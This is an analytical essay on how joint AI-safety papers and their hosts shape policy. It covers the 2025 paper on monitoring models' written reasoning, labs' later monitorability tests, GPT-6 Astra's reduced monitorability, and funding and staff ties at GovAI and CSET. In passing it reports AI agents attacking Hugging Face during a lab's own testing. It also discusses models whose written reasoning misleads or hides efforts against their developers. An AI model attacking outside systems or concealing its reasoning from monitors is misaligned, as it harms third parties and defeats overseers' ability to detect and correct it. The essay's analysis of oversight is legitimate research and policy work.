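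The authors also knew each other's work. Six of them, from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the data company Scale AI, had co-authored the same paper in December 2024. People in this position can settle most questions by commenting on a shared document. The organisers of the 2017 Oxford workshop gathered specialists who had never worked together, which would be much harder to do by email.

Somebody still had to decide whom to invite. One commenter on LessWrong noticed that no one had signed from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling very advanced AI, and understood that the institute had not been invited. Nobody in the thread confirmed this. If the commenter was right, the drafters had the same power over the range of opinions as a workshop host, and they left even less evidence of how they used it.

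### What 41 people could agree on

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models do three things:

- Develop reliable tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.
- Publish the results in system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests.
- Take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

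Each company can still decide how much monitorability it is willing to lose. A company considering a design whose reasoning nobody could read might weigh whether to use it, then record its decision in the system card. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability if training the reasoning directly made the model behave much better.

That last exception touches on an old disagreement. Anthropic once described rewarding a model for good reasoning steps, and not just good results, as possibly the most promising route to safe systems. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter, evidently Rohin Shah, recalled that many people at OpenAI wanted the opposite, because rewarding the steps could teach a model to write reasoning that only looked good. He added that he was still keen on the method himself. Shah was one of the paper's three senior authors, and he would probably have found it difficult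 to sign a flat recommendation against the method.

Korbak and colleagues also take no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let outsiders report problems but could also push companies to tidy up the text. In both cases the authors seem to have handled disagreement, or uncertainty, by leaving the question open. Participants in a workshop might have settled these questions through debate, although several earlier workshops also ended with open questions.

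In the thread, a critic quoted a sentence from the opening section, and one of the paper's authors replied that he couldn't find it in the paper and leaned towards disagreeing with it. Once he saw it in context, he supported the argument but would have preferred slightly different phrasing. He expected the authors to disagree with each other about claims that detailed. A workshop wouldn't necessarily have made him more familiar with the wording, since most people at a workshop don't check every sentence either. The exchange does show that coauthorship is better evidence of support for the three recommendations than for each step of the argument. The paper's disclaimer separates the authors' views from their employers' but doesn't cover disagreements among the authors.

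Another commenter thought the authors were right not to draw a red line, because companies tend to cross such lines as soon as doing so becomes useful. A third welcomed the paper for creating common knowledge of the danger but pointed out that it committed nobody to anything.

### Did the paper change what the labs did?

Over the following year, the labs did much of what the paper recommends, but their own researchers had helped write it, so it is hard to tell whether the paper influenced the labs or they already planned to do these things.

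#### The industry body's version

The clearest trace of influence is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which the labs' own association published that January. The Forum cites Korbak and colleagues for its claims that leading models can't reason at length without writing and that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor them. It repeats the advice on tests and system cards, and on two subjects it takes a firmer position than the paper:

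| Subject | Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of monitorability | Develop them and publish the results | Develop them and publish the results |
| Training the reasoning to look good | Study the effects; some direct training may be worth the cost | All else equal, avoid it |
| Designs that reason without writing | Consider whether to proceed, and record the decision | All else equal, avoid them until other methods give similar insight |
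| Showing the reasoning to the public | No recommendation either way | Declines to recommend it |

The Forum gave firm advice even though it is an industry body. That may have been easy to do, because "all else equal" leaves a company plenty of room and the Forum adds that other considerations can override several of its recommendations. Still, the paper had given the Forum most of its argument. A separate group of researchers also used it as the starting point for a paper on policy options, according to their forum post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*.

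#### Tests and system cards

OpenAI did the most visible work on tests of monitorability. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI also found no meaningful loss of monitorability in two of its large training runs, though it warned that this might change with more training.

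The paper behind these tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, has 12 authors, all from OpenAI. Two of them, Baker and Jakub Pachocki, had signed the joint paper. Five, including those two, had worked on OpenAI's March 2025 study. The company therefore had the people and the research programme before Korbak and Balesni published anything, and it would probably have developed some tests like these without them.

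The joint paper is more likely to have influenced the decision to report results regularly, since it specifically asks for this. In March 2026, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI began to include in its system cards a new measure of how far a model can control its own written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A month later, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from their test suite. Both steps closely fit the first two recommendations. But Baker helped write the recommendations and carry them out, and he may already have wanted his company to take these steps.

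The evidence for the other labs is weaker. In his November 2025 talk, Korbak was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were now discussing monitorability in their system cards. But he had an interest in the paper's success and by then worked at OpenAI. He also didn't say that all three published scores, or that they did so because of the paper.

#### Keeping the reasoning out of the grading

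OpenAI's training practice is the weakest evidence of influence. During one stage of training, automated graders score a model's answers and the model learns to score well. In its December 2025 article, OpenAI described the chain of thought as a private space where the model can think without punishment, which implies that the graders judge the answer and not the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues had already described this as the normal way of training reasoning models, not as something companies should start doing. OpenAI's March 2025 study had warned about the risks of training against a monitor, and Shah's recollection suggests that people at the company had held this view for some time. The joint paper didn't create the practice, but it may have made it more awkward for a company to drop.

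### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the advice

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, it called the decrease in monitorability substantial. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and that preserving monitorability was still a core goal.

Two days earlier, The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth. A conventional Transformer passes information through its layers once for each small piece of text it writes. With recurrent depth, information goes through some of the layers more than once, so the model can do more work before writing anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that this appeals to companies because they can get the same performance with much less computing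 power.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. He also said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*, Korbak, by then an OpenAI employee, attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in their design. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI's researchers later compared the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra and concluded that design decisions, training methods and the wish to save computing power had also contributed.

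OpenAI had in effect followed the three recommendations. It had built the tests, published an unflattering result and weighed that result against others, including evidence that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It then released the model. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who runs Guidelight AI Standards, had written that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Korbak and colleagues had not set such a red line. The Forum came closer by preferring designs that need written reasoning, all else being equal, but OpenAI could answer that all else was not equal.

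The paper gave critics something to hold OpenAI to. Gizmodo's reporter pointed out that Pachocki had co-signed its warning about fragile monitoring a year earlier. Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications, which is roughly what the 2025 paper lacked.

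#### Firmer words from the same writers

Korbak, Balesni and a third signatory, Jasmine Wang, all worked at OpenAI by 2026. Balesni said the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitoring. OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. They disputed this, and Korbak said he believed he was dismissed because of his warnings about monitoring, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right.

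In an open letter after their dismissal, the three wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". This is far stricter than anything in the 2025 paper. Much had changed in between, including the release of Astra, but they also did not have 38 co-authors and three competing employers to satisfy. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed on the need for an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, but they did not propose its terms (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

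Outside drafters would have trouble writing those terms, because the details that matter are among the labs' most closely guarded secrets. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI had suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models. Anthropic, which had recently given the evaluation nonprofit METR employee-like access, told its staff not to share model architectures even with METR. Korbak and Balesni could write in 2025 about how a new design might affect monitoring without knowing what any lab was building, but writing the specification for an actual standard might require someone to see the labs' designs.

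Outsiders have since gained some access. In November 2026, OpenAI named four assessors, including Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal attempts to work against its developers, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The White House Accord and Altman's September promise to match Anthropic explain OpenAI's agreements with the assessors better than the 2025 paper does.

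### The July 2026 workshop

People working on monitoring models' reasoning held a workshop on 20 July 2026, a year after the paper. A Stanford interpretability researcher who attended, and who felt somewhat like an outsider, published an account soon afterwards. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. He wrote that many of the most influential people in the field were there, including technical staff, but he did not identify the host. No guest list or joint paper from the meeting is publicly known.

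He noticed several beliefs that most of the guests seemed to share. They thought it was lucky that models produce readable reasoning, because nobody had designed the technique for safety. Some thought models should ideally do all their computation in writing, and a few favoured a ban on recurrent designs. The guests knew the studies showing that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but they weren't especially worried, because current models rarely mislead people in this way.

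The outsider found this hard to reconcile with the guests' expectation that AI would improve quickly, because they were relying on a weakness of current models. He himself expected slower progress. He also disagreed with what he took to be the prevailing view that developers can make a model safer by keeping dangerous information out of its training data, because he expected future models to work out such information from general knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

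Leading experts on monitoring think it is worth their time, so inviting them meant that few people in the room were likely to question its value. The guest list probably didn't create this belief, since Korbak had called the readable reasoning lucky in his talk eight months earlier, as had the announcement of the 2025 paper. The outsider had a professional bias too. He concluded that the answer was better tools for examining a model's internal states, and admitted that this was unsurprising for someone in his field.

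The 2025 paper, which did not come out of any known meeting, is more cautious than the conversation he describes. Korbak and colleagues devote a section to the limits of monitoring and warn against a false sense of safety. Their co-authors also included interpretability researchers such as Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, who had co-written a survey of that field's open problems. Writers who expect critical readers have reason to add qualifications that people leave out when talking with colleagues. The difference could also reflect one guest's selective memory of a single day.

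Later events partly supported both sides. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations and had signed the 2025 paper, said that not having it would have greatly undermined the work. This fits the guests' confidence in the models of the time. But the outsider had warned against depending on that luck, and OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after the meeting. If anyone in the room already knew about its design, their duty of confidentiality would have kept them from mentioning it while others argued for a ban.

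## How independent are the hosts of labs and funders?

Korbak and Balesni worked outside the labs when they wrote the 2025 paper on monitoring, but both later took jobs at OpenAI. People at GovAI, CSET and other hosts often make similar moves. Many hosts also depend on a few wealthy donors, some of whom were early investors in Anthropic. These ties don't prove that a lab has controlled a paper, but they contributed to two public disputes in 2023, one over a GovAI-led paper on regulating frontier AI and the other over a CSET paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

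### Where the money comes from

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but operated under a sponsoring charity, Effective Ventures, until 2024. In a policy from that period, GovAI wrote that it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations and that most of its money so far had come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

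Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling about $13.0 million. One, for $50,532, paid for a workshop on computing power, so a donor can fund a particular meeting as well as a host's general work.

| Year | GovAI's spending | Open Philanthropy grants with that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $3.0 million |
| 2024 | About $6 million | $3.5 million |
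| 2025 | $11.9 million | $3.4 million, all in February |

The 2024 spending figure is an estimate based on GovAI's remark that its costs grew by almost 100% the following year. The columns also don't match exactly, because one grant can cover several years.

In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI promised to look for a wider range of donors. It also expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years. For 2025, GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors, but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much it still depends on its largest funder.

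The donors' other investments may matter as much as their share. Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. GovAI's policy lists five main institutional funders. Two of them, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each got most of its money from an Anthropic investor, and a third, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, was an investor itself.

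GovAI could therefore refuse all company money and still rely on money from people with a stake in a lab. Most of these investors had supported work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so they probably funded both for similar reasons. Still, they would gain financially if the rules that GovAI's researchers recommend suited Anthropic.

Other hosts have similar backers:

| Host | Large known grants | Links to a lab |
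|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and about $39 million more in 2021 | Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic |
| CAIS | More than $9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023; $6.5 million from the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 | FTX's founder led Anthropic's 2022 funding round; Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, advises xAI |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, announced in 2018 | Open Philanthropy then held a seat on OpenAI's board |
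| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust in 2015 | None known |
| CSER, Cambridge | Grants and donations from several sources | Tallinn co-founded it |

The board seat came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. In 2015, a few months before Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute gave $1.5 million of his money to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy.

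The Leverhulme Trust is the only donor in the table without a known link to an AI company. It is a general research charity whose money comes from the soap business that became Unilever. Less is publicly known about the funding of CASP, the Cambridge programme behind the September 2026 paper.

### Who moves between hosts and labs?

GovAI trains people for the field as well as writing about it. About 18,000 people applied for roughly 80 places on its three-month fellowships in 2025. That year's graduates went on to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. GovAI's donation page also lists OpenAI and CSET among its alumni's employers. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. GovAI doesn't publish how many of those jobs are at labs, although it recently built a database of its alumni's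 careers.

Senior people have moved in both directions:

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director of GovAI | Google DeepMind, 2021 |
| Anne le Roux | GovAI's founding team | Anthropic, as chief of staff to its president, 2023 |
| Emma Bluemke | Research manager at GovAI | Anthropic, 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET, then the White House | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, then OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
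| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Sam Manning | Research at OpenAI | GovAI, 2023 |

Nonprofits seem to lose more senior people to labs than they gain from them, perhaps because labs pay much better. The British government has had more success recruiting from labs. A young researcher who hopes to work at Google DeepMind has some reason to soften criticism of it. But people who leave for a lab can also bring a host's ideas with them, and we can't tell from a list of jobs which happens more often.

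People who left a host sometimes kept a role there. Dafoe was still president of GovAI's advisory board in May 2024, nearly three years after he joined DeepMind. The other members were Toby Ord of Oxford, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley were directors of OpenAI until November 2023.

The board probably had the same members in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. If so, everyone on it except Ord had a role at a lab or at GovAI's biggest funder at the time. The board could only advise, and there is no sign that it interfered with the paper.

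GovAI has since loosened these ties. By the end of 2025, it had a formal board that did not include Dafoe or Cotra. Toner, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge are three of the board's five members, so GovAI is now less connected to the labs but closely connected to other hosts.

#### Conflict-of-interest rules

Under GovAI's rule, staff and affiliates with a moderate conflict of interest should stay out of the relevant decision, and those with a strong conflict shouldn't offer opinions on it either. GovAI also refuses donations it thinks might compromise its independence or accuracy. Employees of CSET and the Oxford and Cambridge groups come under their universities' general rules on outside interests, which don't deal specifically with AI labs.

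Some people have also given up a role or a stake that posed a possible conflict of interest. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later ran the research organisation RAND while serving as a trustee of the body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

At CAIS, Hendrycks resolved a conflict of interest only after it became public. In 2024 CAIS's sister organisation sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures and audits for the largest AI models. Critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the law. He then gave up his shares. Disclosure worked here because the bill's opponents were looking for a conflict, and a position paper is less likely to get that scrutiny.

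### The first test: *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments would have to regulate the most capable general-purpose models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly through theft or open publication.

They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

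- Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law.
- Developers would report to regulators, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.
- Authorities would enforce the standards, perhaps with fines or with licences for releasing a model and even for training one.

The suggested standards covered risk assessment, testing by outside experts, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. If a model posed a severe risk that its developer couldn't reduce, the developer should keep it private and consider deleting it.

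#### Who wrote it?

Four of the 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Another author had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Four listed GovAI, including both corresponding authors.

The title-page notes are more informative than these totals. They credit the six lead authors with convening the project and setting its direction, but credit only Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI with writing. GovAI was the host and one of its researchers was listed first, but two of the three people credited with writing worked for OpenAI, which the proposals would regulate.

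O'Keefe was also a research affiliate of GovAI at the time. GovAI's conflict rule applied to affiliates, but it presumably covered only the organisation's own decisions, not co-authored papers. Otherwise O'Keefe, an OpenAI employee, could hardly have helped write recommendations on how to regulate OpenAI.

The acknowledgements also list Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, among those who commented on the paper. Nobody from Meta was an author. Later that month, Meta released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download. The authors thought developers should not release dangerous models this way until they could do so safely.

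#### Did the paper serve the incumbents?

About seven weeks before the paper appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that the government should license sufficiently capable models and be able to revoke the licences, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #12*. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's researchers had written an academic version of their chief executive's proposal.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a long reply within days, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He pointed out that many of the authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations that those companies' investors funded. But most of his argument would apply even if all the authors had excellent motives.

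He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public use powerful models only through restricted services such as ChatGPT, while the companies' own staff keep full access. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access will become dangerous, because people who want power will try to steal a model, build one or take over an organisation that has one. He thought licensing would increase the danger, because newcomers would need permission to catch up and companies would try to capture what he called an "undemocratic licensing board".

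Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI in medicine and other sensitive areas, and to require disclosure when someone connects it to critical infrastructure. He thought openly shared models would let more people help defend against misuse.

Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively work against that. Their suggestions included subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had supervised. They also thought licences made sense only for the riskiest activities and could be too heavy a burden for the systems of 2023. Howard replied that the paper had missed the main problem, the power of people with full access.

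The effect on newcomers depends heavily on the details. Suppose compliance costs $5 million and a licence takes six months. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, so compliance would add only 5% to that cost for a company already trying to build one. The delay would be much more harmful, because a newcomer might run out of money in six months, while an established lab could live on sales of its existing models. Limits on licensing times might therefore protect newcomers better than the proposed subsidies.

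OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing, which rules about customers' use wouldn't have covered. This counts against Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. His worry about unequal access has held up better, since Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies even without a licensing law.

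#### What the law took up

GovAI wrote in its 2024 report that experts had cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress, and that it also appeared in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. The international report's citation isn't fully independent evidence of influence, because GovAI scholar Ben Clifford managed that project.

Anderljung also helped turn similar ideas into rules as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused.

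| Proposal in the paper | US executive order, October 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Federal guidelines | Code of practice | Each large developer publishes its own safety framework |
| Reporting to government | Yes, for training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with a threshold of 10²⁵ | Yes, for serious safety incidents |
| Penalties | No fines of its own | Fines | Fines |
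| Licences | No | No | No |
| Status | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | In force | In force |

Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as a possible first threshold, and the Biden administration and California later chose the same number. Officials could have arrived at it separately, since it was a round number just above the largest training runs of the time. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which also doesn't require licences.

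Governments therefore took up the visibility and standards proposals and left out licensing, which worried Howard most. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so big companies carry more of the burden than newcomers. That makes it hard to call the eventual laws a victory for incumbents. But licensing had serious support for a while. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed it in September 2023, though Congress didn't pass it.

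#### What research on influence suggests

Howard feared that companies would get too much regulation of the wrong kind, but experts on AI policy seem to worry more about too little. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that they were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

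Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned "academic capture", in which companies influence researchers. These counts reflect expert opinion and don't measure how often capture happens. The interviewers were not complete outsiders, since Wei and Ezell have both written papers with GovAI researchers.

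The labs' lobbying mostly fits the experts' account. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials to regulate general-purpose AI more lightly while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic was more favourable to the bill after its sponsors amended it.

OpenAI's public and private positions are easier to reconcile if the company preferred rules for future models to rules for products it was already selling. *Frontier AI Regulation* was mostly about the next generation of models. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that models at the time didn't appear to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. Two of the lead authors, Anderljung and Korinek, later argued in Lawfare that such abilities were likely enough in the next generation to warrant targeted regulation.

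Perhaps the labs' most plausible influence was therefore on the choice of subject. People who worry about job losses, copyright or biased decisions would have written a different paper. But the subject also suited GovAI, which had studied risks from advanced AI since 2016, before OpenAI had a product to protect.

### The second test: *Decoding Intentions*

A researcher at a host can also have a formal role at a lab. In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that did not come from a convening. Toner had joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder.

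The paper is about costly signals, a concept from the study of international relations. A promise is easy to break, so others have more reason to believe a government or company that will lose money, reputation or freedom of action if it doesn't keep its word. The paper applies the idea to military AI, democratic governments and AI companies.

The paper used OpenAI and Anthropic as its company example. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks and safety tests, which the paper treated as a real signal of concern for safety. But it argued that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed this signal by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. The paper saw this as a sign of restraint, but criticised Anthropic for mentioning it so obscurely that hardly anyone noticed.

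#### Altman's objection

The New York Times reported the following month that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. In an email to colleagues, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. He thought the paper especially harmful while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

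On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. OpenAI reinstated him within days after most of its employees threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, answered that an outside law firm's review had found the dismissal wasn't about product safety or the pace of development. The paper was probably a cause of the mistrust, but not the only one.

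Altman had a reasonable point, because readers could mistake a director's published opinion for inside knowledge, and a director who is unhappy with a company can raise the problem at a board meeting first. Toner also had a good answer, because OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, not to shareholders, so protecting the company's reputation was not her main job.

#### Was the paper biased?

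If Toner's seat at OpenAI influenced the authors, it didn't make them kinder to the company. A sceptic might instead suspect a bias towards Anthropic, because CSET had got most of its money from Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz was an Anthropic investor. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. There is no evidence that any of these people saw the draft or asked for a favourable comparison, and the paper criticises Anthropic too, which counts a little against the suspicion.

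Toner's seat was public knowledge, so readers could take it into account. The funders' stake was harder to notice, because readers would have had to compare Open Philanthropy's grants with Anthropic's investors. Hosts could reasonably disclose both in papers that compare labs.

### Do ties give hosts their access?

Hosts can reply that without such ties they would have nobody to invite. Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage had each worked with GovAI or the Future of Humanity Institute before they signed the 2023 paper as OpenAI employees. Trust from those earlier jobs probably made it easier for them to join. GovAI's researchers also learn what is practical by advising companies on their safety policies.

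This justifies personal ties better than financial ones, since a host evidently doesn't need a lab's money to bring lab staff together. GovAI refused corporate donations and still attracted co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Despite its own stake in openness, Mozilla got staff from Google DeepMind and Meta to sign a paper that criticised the labs' military work.

Criticizing labs doesn't seem to end a host's access to them. Frontier companies sent people to CSET's workshop in July 2025, less than two years after CSET published its criticism in *Decoding Intentions*. Labs also still consult GovAI, despite its criticism of their policies. But these cases don't show what hosts may have left out to avoid trouble, because people who drop a paper have little reason to explain why.

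For comparison, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI, has openly taken company money, starting with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate donations go to general operations so that donors don't have undue influence on its agenda. Companies and nonprofits have equal numbers of board seats. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had seen no evidence that the partnership changed its corporate members' behaviour. The safeguards may have kept companies from controlling the agenda without getting them to act on it.

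### Which safeguards would answer the criticism?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. *Frontier AI Regulation* does this well for its authors, with notes that give their affiliations, main contributions and one contractor's link to OpenAI. A host could also name its largest funders and any stake they hold in the companies under discussion. GovAI could use its alumni database to publish the share of its alumni who work at labs.

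Mixed funding would help more, but only if the donors are independent of each other. If GovAI replaced half of its Open Philanthropy money with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its funding would look more balanced, but its donors would still include major Anthropic investors. Public research grants or money from a general charity such as the Leverhulme Trust would make a bigger difference, but governments have their own interests, and ordinary research grants can take too long for a paper on a fast-moving subject.

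Published guest lists, like those from the workshops in Oxford in 2017 and San Francisco in 2019, would show who had a chance to shape a paper without signing it. The authorship note in *Frontier AI Regulation* doesn't list who attended the workshop on its draft. Guest lists could identify participants who need anonymity by type of employer, such as "two people from frontier labs".

Critics are most useful before authors settle on their proposals, and GovAI did consult some. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Howard, whose essay started as a critical review of the paper. Both debated the proposals with Anderljung and O'Keefe in GovAI's *Webinar* that summer.

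The Brookings Institution held a similar public event on *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) in September. Korinek, a lead author, moderated a panel of his co-author Gillian Hadfield, Hendrycks of CAIS, and Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of licensing new technologies. These events gave critics a public hearing, but only after the paper was out.

The four safeguards deal with different suspicions:

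| Safeguard | What it could reveal or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funders, their stakes and staff moves | Hidden financial interests | Self-censorship by people who want a job at a lab |
| Mixed funding | One donor's power to end a host's work | Donors who share the same views and investments |
| Published guest lists | Labs that shaped a text without signing it | Private comments before or after the meeting |
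| Critics at the drafting stage | A subject or set of options that suits the labs | Objections that the lead drafters reject |

Including critics in the drafting would probably have done the most to answer Howard. Disclosure couldn't have changed the fact that two OpenAI employees helped write the text. A lead author who shared his views might have insisted on a section about unequal access, or refused to sign without one. Hosts may hesitate to invite critics because they make a joint paper slower to write and less definite, but adding a public note of dissent would take much less time than rewriting the whole paper.
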